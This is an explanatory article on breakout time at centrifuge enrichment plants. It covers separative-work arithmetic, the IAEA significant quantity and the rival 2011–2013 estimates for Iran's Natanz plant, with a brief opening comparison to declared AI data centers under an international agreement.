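# Breakout time in centrifuge enrichment plants and its parallel in AI data centers

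## Enrichment work and what breakout time measures

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb, counting from its decision to do so and using the plants and uranium it already has. Diplomats and analysts have applied the measure mainly to Iran, which built its enrichment program on gas centrifuges, machines that also make fuel for civilian power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets states without nuclear weapons develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes if they accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check declared nuclear material. A lawful, inspected enrichment plant could therefore still make enough material for a bomb within weeks or months. Writers on AI governance have applied the idea to computing. They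 worry that a state could report a data center under an international agreement, run finished AI models there, and then quickly switch it to training a model that the agreement forbids.

### Uranium, centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235). These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. Only U-235 can keep a chain reaction going by itself, and enrichment raises its share. The two isotopes are hard to separate chemically because they react almost identically, so commercial plants use the small difference in weight.

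A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium, at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate near the wall and leave the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade, in which each step enriches the output of the one before. Enriched product leaves one end of the cascade, and the leftover depleted uranium, called tails, leaves the other.

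Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20% U-235, and most power reactors run on LEU of 3 to 5%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. The 20% border matters to inspectors because the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) classes HEU as "direct use" material, from which a state could make an explosive without further enrichment. But the physicist Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), calls a weapon made from 20% uranium hardly practical because it would take so much material.

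Published accounts differ on whether a fuel plant can make weapons-grade uranium. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an overview from the industry's trade body, uranium for weapons would have to come from plants specially designed to produce it. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, conclude that a cascade built for reactor fuel can start turning its own product into HEU within days, because a centrifuge holds very little gas at any moment and the cascade settles into new work quickly. The operator can use batch recycling, which feeds enriched uranium back through cascades whose connections are unchanged, or cascade interconnection, which links cascades so that one feeds the next. A purpose-built plant would be more efficient, but the state does not need one. The time required depends on how much sorting is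 left to do and how much capacity is available to do it.

### Counting the work

The industry counts enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). SWU measure both the work a task needs and the work a machine does in a year, so dividing the task's SWU by the plant's yearly capacity gives the number of years the task takes.

Behind the unit stands a function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived. For uranium in which U-235 makes up a fraction x, the value is

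V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

It is zero for an even mixture and grows as the material becomes purer in either isotope. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails, with U-235 fractions xF, xP and xT. The separative work is the value of everything that comes out, less the value of what went in:

SWU = P · V(xP) + T · V(xT) − F · V(xF)

The amounts of feed and tails follow from conservation of total mass (F = P + T) and of U-235 (F · xF = P · xP + T · xT), which together give F / P = (xP − xT) / (xF − xT). Since V is a pure number, the unit comes out in kilograms. Wood and colleagues warn against reading it as energy. It measures separation effort, and the electricity needed per unit depends on the technology. With Dirac's function, a given centrifuge does roughly the same number of units a year whatever the concentration of the gas,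 so simple division gives a usable first estimate.

By the balance equations, making one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium (90% U-235) from natural uranium (0.711% U-235) with tails at 0.3% takes 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8689 for the feed, so the work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

If the plant starts from LEU at 3.5% and strips it only until the tails match natural uranium, one kilogram of product takes 32 kg of LEU and leaves 31 kg of tails. The value of the feed is 3.0846, so the separative work is 1.8 + 151.0 − 98.8, or about 54 SWU.

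| | From natural uranium, tails at 0.3% | From 3.5% LEU, tails at natural level |
|---|---|---|
| Feed per kg of weapons-grade uranium | 218 kg | 32 kg |
| Work per kg | 193 SWU | 54 SWU |
| Work for 25 kg | about 4,800 SWU | about 1,350 SWU |
| Time for 5,000 machines at 1 SWU a year each | about a year | about 14 weeks |

The operator chooses the level of the tails, and leaving more U-235 behind takes more uranium but less work. In ordinary commerce, the choice depends on the prices of uranium and enrichment. In a World Nuclear Association example, one kilogram of 5% fuel takes 7.9 SWU with tails at 0.25% and 8.9 SWU with tails at 0.20%, and the extra unit of work saves about a kilogram of natural uranium. A state in a hurry would waste uranium to save time. In 2021, Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank, used a spreadsheet by the weapons physicist Richard Garwin to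 show that with tails at 0.4%, the work for a kilogram at 90% drops from the 193 SWU above to about 170. Two analysts who agree on everything else about a plant can therefore publish figures more than a tenth apart because they assume different tails.

### Why a few thousand centrifuges are enough

The difference between 193 and 54 SWU is the work already done to make the LEU. The tails in the LEU example are equivalent to natural uranium and can be reused as feed, so enriching natural uranium to 90% takes the same total work whether it is done directly or by way of LEU. Making the reactor fuel took 139 of the 193 SWU, or 72%, even though the fuel is only 3.5% U-235. Holdren calculates nearly the same share, 71%, for fuel at 5%, a final product at 93%, and tails at 0.3% throughout.

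Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 3.5% U-235 removes most of the uranium-238 that must be removed to reach 90%, though the percentages make it look like a small step. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of U-235. Fuel enriched to 3.5% has about 28, and weapons-grade uranium has one for every nine atoms of U-235. Making reactor fuel therefore removes about 112 of the 140 unwanted atoms, so a plant that continues to weapons grade has far less material to push through its machines. According to the World Nuclear Association, one tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of power reactor fuel or, conceivably, 5.6 kg of weapons-grade uranium. A state that holds stocks above reactor grade has even less work left. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) estimates that uranium enriched to 20%, which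 some research reactors use, has already had about 90% of the work done to reach weapons grade.

The other half of the explanation is how much fuel a reactor consumes. A typical large power reactor, rated at 1,000 megawatts of electricity, needs about 140,000 SWU a year according to the World Nuclear Association, and Holdren calculates 146,000 from the annual fuel load. American reactor operators bought 15 million SWU in 2024, according to US Energy Information Administration data reported by Power Magazine. The country's reactors have a combined capacity of about 97,000 megawatts, so operators bought about 155,000 SWU per 1,000 megawatts. Purchases in a single year may not match consumption exactly, but they confirm the order of magnitude.

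At 5,000 SWU a year, the plant of 5,000 simple machines would take 28 years to enrich one year's fuel for one large reactor, so it is close to useless as a source of reactor fuel. But it can make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in about a year from natural uranium, or in a little over three months if it starts with enough LEU.

Iran's own program was larger, but it too had less capacity than a power reactor needs and enough for several bombs a year. Holdren cites estimates that before June 2025 all its centrifuges together could do 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. The country's one power reactor, at Bushehr, needs around 150,000, and Russia supplies its fuel. Even the lower estimate would have been enough to enrich uranium for about six bombs a year, with a generous allowance of 50 kg of HEU each. Holdren thinks Iran most likely wanted a weapons option, insurance against a Russian cutoff, and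 a start on fueling reactors it might build later. He does not take its enrichment capacity as proof of a weapons program.

Wood and colleagues note that an enrichment plant big enough to supply one commercial reactor could make enough HEU for dozens of weapons a year. They also explain why telling states to buy their fuel abroad has limited force. Buying abroad is usually cheaper, but enrichment is a small part of the cost of nuclear power. Even at triple the market price, a national plant would raise the cost of electricity by less than 10%, which a government can present as a modest premium for energy security. They add that the market's record of never failing does little to strengthen the case for buying abroad, because the market has mostly linked suppliers and customers who were already on good terms.

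Breakout time can't be calculated from the number of centrifuges alone, because their performance varies enormously. Iran's first-generation model did 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, according to *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* by Heinonen (2015), a former IAEA safeguards official. A typical modern commercial machine in Europe or the United States does about 50, on Holdren's figures, so a hundred of those would match the whole plant of 5,000. "A few thousand centrifuges" therefore refers to early, weak machines.

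The division also gives a best case for the state. It assumes that every machine runs at its rated output from the first day, that none breaks, and that changing the plant over costs no time. Henderson makes this caveat about his own spreadsheet exercise, and the Arms Control Association lists the points on which published estimates part ways:

- the real efficiency of newer machines, which have a shorter public record than the old ones
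- the time the operator needs to reconfigure the cascades
- the number of centrifuges that would fail along the way, and how fast the state could install more
- the allowance for material lost in making the weapon

### The significant quantity

The worked example used 25 kg because the number is common in this literature. It comes from the IAEA's "significant quantity", the agency's planning figure for one bomb, and people misquote it fairly often.

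The IAEA sets the significant quantity for HEU at 25 kg of contained U-235, so the total mass of uranium needed depends on the enrichment. At 90% it is 27.8 kg (25 divided by 0.9), and at 20% it is 125 kg. By this measure, 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium at 90% enrichment contains only 22.5 kg of U-235, which is 10% less than a significant quantity.

It is easy to confuse the mass of U-235 with the total mass of uranium. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, correctly converts the significant quantity to about 28 kg of metal at 90% enrichment in its text, but a note to its table defines breakout time by 25 kg of 90% uranium. The Arms Control Association writes of 25 kg of HEU, which would be too low by a factor of five at the bottom of the HEU range.

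For weapons-grade uranium, the slip is small but noticeable. Starting from natural uranium, a full significant quantity raises the work in the example from about 4,800 to 5,400 SWU, and the plant of 5,000 machines would need 56 weeks instead of 50. Starting from LEU, the work rises from 1,350 to 1,500 SWU, and the time from 14 weeks to nearly 16. Heinonen uses a round 5,000 SWU for one significant quantity from natural uranium and finds that 9,000 of Iran's first-generation machines, at 1 SWU a year each, would need six to seven months. His total falls between the 5,400 SWU for tails at 0.3% and the roughly 4,700 SWU implied by Henderson's figure for tails at 0.4%.

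The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The figure includes an allowance for losses in manufacture, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common habit of treating it as the minimum for a bomb. The IAEA uses it to schedule inspections, which have to be frequent enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. For plutonium, the other bomb material, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg and the IAEA uses 8 kg. Moore notes that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that many already consider too small, so member states treat any change as a political question. Experienced weapons states have built warheads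 with less than the significant quantity, but the Arms Control Association argues that a state which has never built or tested a device would probably need the full amount or more. That makes the figure reasonable for breakout estimates for newcomers, though it remains a convention.

### When the clock starts and when it stops

The word "breakout" also has a legal sense, in which a state breaks out of its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Breakout time relates to the technical sense, and three factors determine how long it is.

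Breakout time starts when the state decides to enrich for weapons, not when inspectors notice, so it has to be read together with detection time. If a state needs 14 weeks and the IAEA finds out after three, other governments have 11 weeks left to act. Wood and colleagues describe deterrence through timely detection as the working premise of safeguards, which cannot physically stop a state and are useful only if the alarm comes early enough for a political response.

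Breakout time depends on what the state already has when it starts. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, identifies the inputs as enrichment capacity and the mass and U-235 content of the stockpile that the state can feed in. The same plant can need a year to produce a bomb's worth of material when it has no LEU in stock, but only 14 weeks once it has accumulated enough, without adding any centrifuges. A limit on the stockpile can therefore lengthen breakout time, just as a limit on centrifuges can.

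Breakout time ends when the plant has produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The uranium is still in the form of hexafluoride, about 40 kg of it by the conversion in *Uranium*. The state would still need a working weapon design. As the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* explains, it would also have to convert the hexafluoride to powder, make a metal core, assemble the core with the other parts of the weapon and fit the weapon to a missile or other means of delivery.

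Estimates for these later steps vary far more than those for enrichment. The IAEA estimates that turning pure HEU compounds into finished metal parts takes one to three weeks. This "conversion time" assumes that the state already has the factories, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part. It excludes transport and final assembly. The agency chose these assumptions for planning inspections, where assuming a well-prepared adversary is safer.

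Estimates for Iran are longer. US intelligence agencies judged in 2015 that Iran would need about a year for the work other than making the fissile material, and a State Department official gave the Congressional Research Service about the same figure in April 2022. General Mark Milley, then the senior US military officer, said "several months" in March 2023 but did not explain his assumptions. The Arms Control Association cites a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 that estimated about two years for the whole path to a bomb and six months for the uranium alone. Holdren reports a range of one month to a year for building the weapon once the material is available.

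These periods can overlap with breakout time. The American estimate of 2015 assumed that Iran could work on the weapon while its centrifuges were running, so a year of enrichment and a year of weapon work would take about one year in total. When enrichment takes only weeks, the weapon work takes longer, and breakout time is a poor guide to when a usable bomb would exist. Governments still focus on breakout time because enrichment happens in large plants that inspectors can visit, while metalworking and assembly are easier to hide and their progress is harder to measure.

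Some analysts use a lower enrichment level as the end point for breakout. In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) said Iran's breakout time was zero because it held enough 60% enriched uranium to be sure of making an explosive directly from it. Less than three months earlier, a State Department official had estimated that Iran could produce one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in as little as a week. Most of the disagreement is over the end point. Albright and Burkhard count highly enriched uranium below weapons grade as bomb material, in keeping with the IAEA's "direct use" category, while the official estimate measures the time to weapons-grade uranium. Both positions are defensible, but the resulting estimates do not belong in the same series.

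Critics on the opposite side say that measuring the time to a single bomb makes the danger look more immediate than it is. A state that broke out for one untested weapon would risk military attack and severe pressure for something it could not rely on, and the Arms Control Association considers such a plan highly improbable. A state that wanted several weapons would need more material and therefore more time, which would increase the risk of being stopped. The reply is that the measure is meant to trigger a response, and governments would not want to wait for a second bomb's worth of material before beginning one.

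Breakout time also does not measure intent. According to the World Nuclear Association, Japan had installed about 75,000 SWU a year of newer capacity at its Rokkasho plant. By the simple division above, that capacity could do the enrichment work for one significant quantity from natural uranium in under four weeks. The Arms Control Association observed in 2020 that Iran's breakout time had fallen considerably over the previous year, while the country's political calculation did not appear to have shifted toward building a bomb.

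### Secret plants

Every breakout estimate assumes that the state uses its declared plants, which the IAEA knows about and monitors with instruments. A state could instead enrich at a site it has never reported, which analysts sometimes call a "sneak-out". According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the US government long considered this more likely for Iran, though whether it still does is unclear. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of such a plant making fissile material. CRS concludes that the breakout concept "does not accurately measure Tehran's nuclear weapons capability". It also quotes a State Department official who said the concept was useful for quantifying negotiating goals and helpful in "selling [the 2015 agreement] politically".

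In a sneak-out, speed matters less than staying hidden, because a secret plant can spend two years enriching uranium if nobody finds it. Wood and colleagues are pessimistic about finding one, because a centrifuge plant uses little electricity, emits little that distant sensors could detect and can fit in an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors need other ways to find it, such as intelligence or access to suspicious sites and centrifuge manufacturing records.

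A hidden plant with 5,000 simple centrifuges would need about a year to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium. If it started with LEU taken from the declared stockpile, it would need 14 weeks, but about 800 kg of safeguarded material would then be missing from the IAEA's accounts.

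## Natanz from 2008 to 2013 and the rival estimates

The 14 weeks and the year in the examples above come from simple division, which assumes that a plant built for reactor fuel can put its whole capacity into making weapons-grade uranium. Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, gave analysts a real case for testing that assumption. It began making 3.5% LEU in February 2007, and every quarter the IAEA reported how much the plant had produced and how many centrifuges it was running. Although the analysts all worked from those reports, their estimates in the autumn of 2011 of how long Iran needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb ranged from two to 19 months.

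### Recycling or rebuilding

Batch recycling needs no rebuilding, so work can begin almost at once. But it wastes material, because each pass through the cascades leaves tails that are still enriched, and an operator in a hurry discards them. Cascade interconnection saves most of that material by feeding the tails from one group of cascades into another. However, technicians first have to rebuild part of the plant, and the machines they are working on produce nothing during the rebuilding.

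Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge*, simulated a fuel plant switching to weapons-grade uranium production by either route. He applied a mathematical model from the 1980s to a first-generation machine of the Pakistani type that Iran had copied. For interconnection, he used an arrangement developed in Pakistan, which would require the operator to rebuild about a third of the machines.

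| Starting point | | Batch recycling | Cascade interconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 6,000 machines | Weapons-grade uranium per year | 38–40 kg | 91 kg |
| | Natural uranium used per kg | 930 kg | 280 kg |
| LEU at 3.5%, 2,000 machines | Weapons-grade uranium per year | 107–113 kg | 93 kg |
| | LEU used per kg | 90 kg | 32 kg |

Recycling is a poor method when the plant starts from natural uranium, because the plant uses most of its effort to make LEU and then discards most of that LEU in the later passes. Interconnection yields more than twice as much, and Glaser thinks it would be the better choice even if the rebuilding took several months.

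Starting from LEU reverses the order, and recycling now yields more than interconnection. With a third of the machines, it yields more than all 6,000 could make from natural uranium by either method. Recycling is faster because it leaves more U-235 in the tails, which reduces the work needed to about 45 SWU per kilogram of product, compared with about 54 for interconnection. The LEU that recycling wastes took a great deal of work to make, but the operator did that work before the breakout began.

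The simulated plant settled into its new operation within days, as Wood and colleagues also found.

Glaser therefore worried more about LEU stocks than about rebuilding. A state with enough LEU doesn't need to rebuild the plant, so inspectors watching the plant's connections would miss the state's fastest route. He recommended keeping stocks of enriched hexafluoride in the civilian fuel cycle as small as possible, and the 2015 agreement with Iran later set a limit of this kind.

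His output figures are too high, however, because he assumed that each machine did 2.5 SWU a year, while Iran's did 0.75 to 1 by Heinonen's figures. Correcting this cuts every yearly total by 60 to 70%. At the lower rate, two thousand machines fed with LEU would make 32 to 45 kg a year by recycling, and the first 25 kg would take seven to nine months instead of 12 weeks. Six thousand interconnected machines starting from natural uranium would make 27 to 36 kg a year.

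In a note at the time, Glaser calculated from published Iranian figures that the machines might produce only about 1.32 SWU if the figures referred to the mass of uranium. He thought this more plausible than the figures referring to the mass of uranium hexafluoride, which gave an even lower result. Hexafluoride weighs nearly 1.5 times as much as the uranium it contains, so the same calculation would give about 0.89 SWU, the value analysts later derived from inspection data.

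The correction lowers both methods by the same proportion, so his comparison of them still holds. It also doesn't affect estimates that start from the capacity of the whole plant. Glaser's 2,000 machines would supply 5,000 SWU a year. Iran would have needed 5,000 to 6,700 real machines to match that, roughly the number running at Natanz in 2011.

A shortage of LEU would have been harder to overcome. Recycling for a full year at Glaser's rate would consume about 10 tonnes of it. According to Jones (2013), in *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stocks Can Produce Enough HEU*, Iran held about 4.6 tonnes at 3.5% in August 2013, enough for about 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium at 90 kg of LEU per kilogram. Glaser's "more than 100 kg" a year therefore indicates how fast Iran could have made material for its first bomb or two, but greatly overstates how much it could have made in a year.

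### Two months or six

Gregory Jones, an analyst at the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a Washington research group, had been publishing breakout estimates for Iran since 2008. His first estimate was two to four years. By June 2011, he estimated that Iran would need 62 days to make 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium at Natanz by batch recycling.

Jones's main critic was David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), another Washington research group. ISIS did not usually play down the danger. When Glaser and R. Scott Kemp estimated in 2009 that Iran would need roughly one to three years, ISIS's *Correcting the Record* called the estimate flawed, partly because it ignored how much faster a secret plant fed with LEU could be. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program* records that in September 2011 ISIS objected to Jones's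 shorter estimate, calling his method unreliable "even as a worst case". ISIS's own estimate was six months.

In *Recalibrating Tehran's Nuclear Breakout Capability*, Jones (2011) explained why the gap mattered. He wrote that "diplomatically six months is an eternity", while a two-month dash might be over before other governments could respond. Albright and Walrond (2011) replied eight days later in *Debunking Gregory Jones Again*, and Jones answered once more in November.

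**The amount needed.** Both sides used 20 kg. Jones disagreed about the amount with Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, who called Jones's two-month estimate a product of stacked worst-case assumptions. According to Jones and Fitzpatrick (2011), in *IISS-NPEC Exchange*, the IISS took the IAEA's 25 kg and added half as much again for losses in making a first weapon, for a total of 37.5 kg. Jones objected that the IAEA's figure already allowed for such losses, which is correct under the agency's own definition. He also pointed out that the builders of the Hiroshima bomb, the first people to work with HEU metal, probably lost no more than a few percent.

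The IISS estimated that Iran would need 26 weeks to produce enough uranium for a bomb by batch recycling. If time is proportional to the amount of uranium, 20 kg would take 14 weeks, so nearly half of the IISS estimate comes from the larger amount it allowed for a bomb.

Jones and ISIS disagreed about units. In March 2010 ISIS wrote that Natanz, then at 3,400 SWU a year, could turn LEU into 105 to 130 kg of weapons-grade uranium annually. Jones recalculated this as 71 to 88 kg and called the original a mistake. Albright and Walrond answered that they had meant kilograms of hexafluoride, which fits the figures, since 105 and 130 kg of hexafluoride contain almost exactly 71 and 88 kg of uranium. But in his next reply, *Going Nowhere Fast*, Jones (2011) observed that the figure for natural uranium in the same ISIS paragraph is correct only as kilograms of uranium. By then ISIS had admitted that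 it had sometimes not stated its units. An analyst who read the hexafluoride figures as kilograms of uranium would have overestimated output by almost half.

**Machine performance.** Jones credited each centrifuge with 0.89 SWU a year. ISIS thought the figure might have dropped to 0.74, citing frequent breakages and erratic running. Jones replied that his estimate did not depend on the performance of individual machines. He had derived the whole plant's capacity, 4,600 SWU a year, from the LEU it actually produced, which already reflected any broken or weak machines. When the next inspection report implied only 4,300 SWU, he recalculated and still got a breakout time of 62 days, because Iran had meanwhile added to its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%.

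This answer is good but incomplete. ISIS was also concerned that machines that broke often while making fuel might do worse in a new role, and output data from ordinary operation cannot show whether they would. If one still accepts ISIS's figure of 0.74 and keeps the number of machines the same, the estimate rises from 62 days to about 75.

The estimates differed on set-up time because Fitzpatrick assumed that Iran would rebuild the plant, while Jones and ISIS did not. Fitzpatrick argued that interconnection was "tried and true" and that nobody had used batch recycling in practice. By the IISS's own calculation, rebuilding raised the time from 26 weeks to 84. Jones found it unrealistic that a state racing against discovery would choose a method that took three times as long, and Glaser's results for a plant with LEU in stock support him.

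Jones could also point to a practical demonstration. On February 9, 2010, Iran began feeding its LEU back into an ordinary cascade at the pilot plant at Natanz, and two days later the cascade was producing uranium enriched to nearly 20%. Recycling had worked, and the equipment had settled within days. But Iran had stopped well short of weapons grade, and ISIS's doubts were about enrichment beyond that point. It cited a former IAEA official who questioned whether the cascades could reach weapons grade as directly as Jones assumed.

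ISIS expected cascades designed for fuel to lose a lot of capacity in the last part of the enrichment. Jones relied on Glaser's simulation, which showed a loss of 3%, and estimated that this added about a third of a day. Albright and Walrond replied that Glaser's calculations did not apply to Natanz and that Glaser knew this, but they did not explain why in detail. Jones calculated that doubling the length of the last part, which made up only about a fifth of his total, would raise his estimate from 62 days to 74.

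ISIS also said that Iran had used "much more feed than expected" whenever it started a new operation. Jones calculated from the inspection reports that the pilot plant had used about 60 kg more LEU than theory predicted. Producing enough material for one bomb by batch recycling would take about 1,870 kg of LEU, so a similar loss would raise that requirement by 3.2%, and Iran had more than enough LEU to cover it.

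The objections that can be measured account for only about three of the six months. Doubling the last part of the work and lowering each machine's output to 0.74 SWU raises Jones's estimate from 62 days to about 89. The other three months came from ISIS's own model, which an unnamed centrifuge expert had built for a plant with unchanged connections. Jones's central complaint was that ISIS did not publish the calculations.

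He also had a strong point about ISIS's estimates of breakout time, which went from "less than six months" in February 2010 to "at least six months" by October 2011. In that time, Natanz had gone from 2,500 to 4,300 SWU a year, Iran's LEU had more than doubled, and the country had begun stockpiling uranium enriched to nearly 20%. Albright and Walrond attributed the longer estimate to breakages and falling output per machine. Those problems explain why capacity grew more slowly than the number of centrifuges, but not why a plant with 70% more capacity would need more time.

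Official estimates were closer to ISIS's. Albright and Walrond reported that the US Department of Energy had estimated breakout time at Natanz at about a year, and Israel at six months to a year. Jones fairly objected that these estimates were a year and a half old, but growth in the plant would not have shortened breakout time from a year to two months.

ISIS and Jones disagreed partly over whether their figures were minimum times or realistic estimates. ISIS said that it used simple SWU arithmetic only to find the shortest possible time, and that six months was realistic for a troubled plant. Jones said his two months assumed only that Natanz would keep working as it had been. He asked whether ISIS's six months was a best estimate or a worst case, and the exchange ended without an answer. Two months was defensible in 2011 as a minimum, but as a forecast of an Iranian attempt it depended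 on a last stage that Iran had never tried.

### How the estimates converged

In October 2012 ISIS published a new estimate that breakout at Natanz would take at least two to four months for one significant quantity. The estimate is excerpted in *Iran's Enrichment Pace*, a page of the United States Institute of Peace's Iran Primer. Much of the change reflects growth in the plant rather than a concession to Jones. Jones's tables show that monthly LEU production rose by about two thirds between the autumn of 2011 and the summer of 2012. That alone would shorten a six-month breakout time to a little over three and a half months, and a larger stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20% would shorten it further.

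Jones moved in the opposite direction. His estimate was still two months in May 2013, although Natanz had grown by almost half since June 2011. His 2011 method should have given a shorter time, so he had evidently become more cautious. In September 2013 he cut the estimate to six weeks, although little had changed in Iran since May. He attributed the cut to a new analysis showing that batch recycling was faster and less wasteful than he had thought.

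By that autumn the two sides' estimates nearly agreed. ISIS's October 2013 study, co-written by the centrifuge expert Houston Wood, estimated that Iran would need 1.0 to 1.6 months to make 25 kg if it used all its uranium enriched to nearly 20%, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*. With only the 3.5% stock, it would need 1.9 to 2.2 months, according to a passage quoted in the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom (2013). Jones estimated six weeks with the higher stock and eight without it, for 20 kg. Without the higher stock, ISIS's figures work out to between 2.6 and 3 kg a week and Jones's to 2.5. ISIS had said in 2011 that Jones greatly understated the time Iran needed, but its own figures now implied slightly faster production than his.

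ISIS and Jones still differed on how many bombs the stock would yield. ISIS said the 3.5% LEU alone was enough for about four significant quantities (100 kg). Jones found batch recycling could extract only 64 kg from all of Iran's enriched uranium, enough for about three bombs at 20 kg each. If ISIS was counting the same 4.6 tonnes, it was assuming about 46 kg of LEU per kilogram of product, which is much closer to Glaser's figure for interconnection than to his figure for recycling.

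Other estimates from those years show how much the result depends on the inputs. In September 2012, a month before ISIS estimated two to four months, Zarif (2012), of the American Enterprise Institute's Critical Threats Project, wrote that Iran could make 25 kg at Natanz in three weeks, or 15 kg in one week. The time falls faster than the amount, probably because the first kilograms can be made with little work from the stock enriched to nearly 20%, while the rest has to come from ordinary LEU. For Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, he estimated 4.3 months for 25 kg and 1.9 months for 15 kg.

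At the other extreme, an Iranian study claimed that producing 25 kg would take at least 18 months. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Underestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon* used the Iranian study's data, corrected what the institute regarded as mistakes, and arrived at two to three months.

In explaining how it chooses its assumptions, the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) later wrote in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that analysts should avoid arbitrarily assigning difficulties to Iran, since the program can do better than expected as well as worse. Jones had said something similar about breakages in 2011.

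Heinonen's estimates of March 2015 show that breakout estimates also depend on whether they count only the centrifuges that are running or all those installed. Iran had about 9,000 first-generation machines running and nearly 9,000 more idle. With 3.5% LEU as feed, he estimated three months for the running machines and four to six weeks for the full 18,000. Dividing the work required by the plant's capacity gives similar times. One significant quantity from LEU takes about 1,500 SWU, so at 0.75 to 1 SWU per machine a year, 9,000 centrifuges need nine to twelve weeks and 18,000 need four to six. He added that 1,000 newer machines already installed at Natanz, rated at 5 SWU a year each, would cut the times for the full plant by a third, though adding up the capacities gives a reduction closer to a quarter.

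| Estimate | Amount | Conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, June 2011 | 20 kg | Natanz, recycling | 2 months |
| Albright and Walrond, October 2011 | 20 kg | Natanz, connections unchanged | at least 6 months |
| IISS, February 2011, in Jones and Fitzpatrick | 37.5 kg | recycling / rebuilding | 26 / 84 weeks |
| Zarif, September 2012 | 25 kg | Natanz | 3 weeks |
| ISIS, October 2012, in The Iran Primer | one significant quantity | Natanz, both stocks | at least 2–4 months |
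| Jones, September 2013 | 20 kg | with / without the stock at nearly 20% | 6 / 8 weeks |
| ISIS, October 2013, in IBTimes UK and Israel Hayom | 25 kg | with / without the stock at nearly 20% | 1.0–1.6 / 1.9–2.2 months |
| Heinonen, March 2015 | about 27 kg | LEU, 9,000 / 18,000 machines | 3 months / 4–6 weeks |

### When "within weeks" is true

Iran would have needed a stock of enriched uranium to break out within weeks at any time in this period. Heinonen estimates that breakout from natural uranium would have taken about three months, even with all 18,000 machines running.

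Starting from 3.5% LEU, a plant needs a capacity of about 13,000 SWU a year to make a significant quantity in six weeks. By Jones's count, Iran had about 8,000 SWU a year in operation in August 2013, enough to do it in roughly ten weeks. Iran could have approached six weeks only by starting its idle machines and getting them to perform as well as the rest. The operator also needs enough LEU, about 0.9 tonnes if it rebuilds part of the plant and about 2.5 tonnes if it recycles. Iran had enough for either method by 2011.

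A large stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20% shortens breakout time much more. In 2011 Jones calculated that with about 160 kg of it, Natanz could make 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium in two weeks, and he expected Iran to have that much by late 2012. Iran did not have that much by then. It had produced about 252 kg by August 2013, but it had turned half of this into an oxide for research reactor fuel, leaving only 126 kg as hexafluoride. Centrifuges can enrich only hexafluoride gas, so Iran would have had to convert the oxide back before enriching it further. ISIS's shortest estimates in 2012 had the same weakness, since they relied on hexafluoride that Iran was already scheduled to convert.

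The shortest time in ISIS's 2013 study, one to two weeks, was for a secret plant with an ideal arrangement and very good machines. No one had shown that Iran had such a plant. For the declared plants, "within weeks" meant as little as four weeks by 2013 if Iran used all its uranium enriched to nearly 20%, and up to about ten weeks if it used only its 3.5% stock. Both figures depend on the centrifuges continuing to work as they had and the last part of the enrichment going smoothly.

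Either figure leaves other governments little time. Heinonen thought the IAEA would notice an open violation within two weeks at worst, and its Board of Governors would need another one or two weeks to act. If Iran tried to hide the violation, inspectors might have to rely on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyze. A second round to confirm the result would take another month or so, and the enrichment would be finished by then.

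Jones thought even an open attempt would be hard to stop. He read IAEA rules as allowing a state to make HEU if it gave notice, perhaps only a day ahead. Iran could therefore have said the material was for a research reactor and kept the inspectors in place while it enriched. He doubted that the United States would bomb a plant still under safeguards. In 2012, by contrast, ISIS expected the IAEA or the United States to detect any breakout over the following year. It judged an attempt too risky for Iran in the near term, given the long breakout times at Natanz and Fordow and the likelihood of a forceful military response.

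## The 2015 Iran agreement and the one-year target

In November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany). Under the deal, Iran stopped enriching uranium to nearly 20% and diluted or converted the stock it had. ISIS estimated that this lengthened breakout time from about one month to about two, although Iran kept its centrifuges in place.

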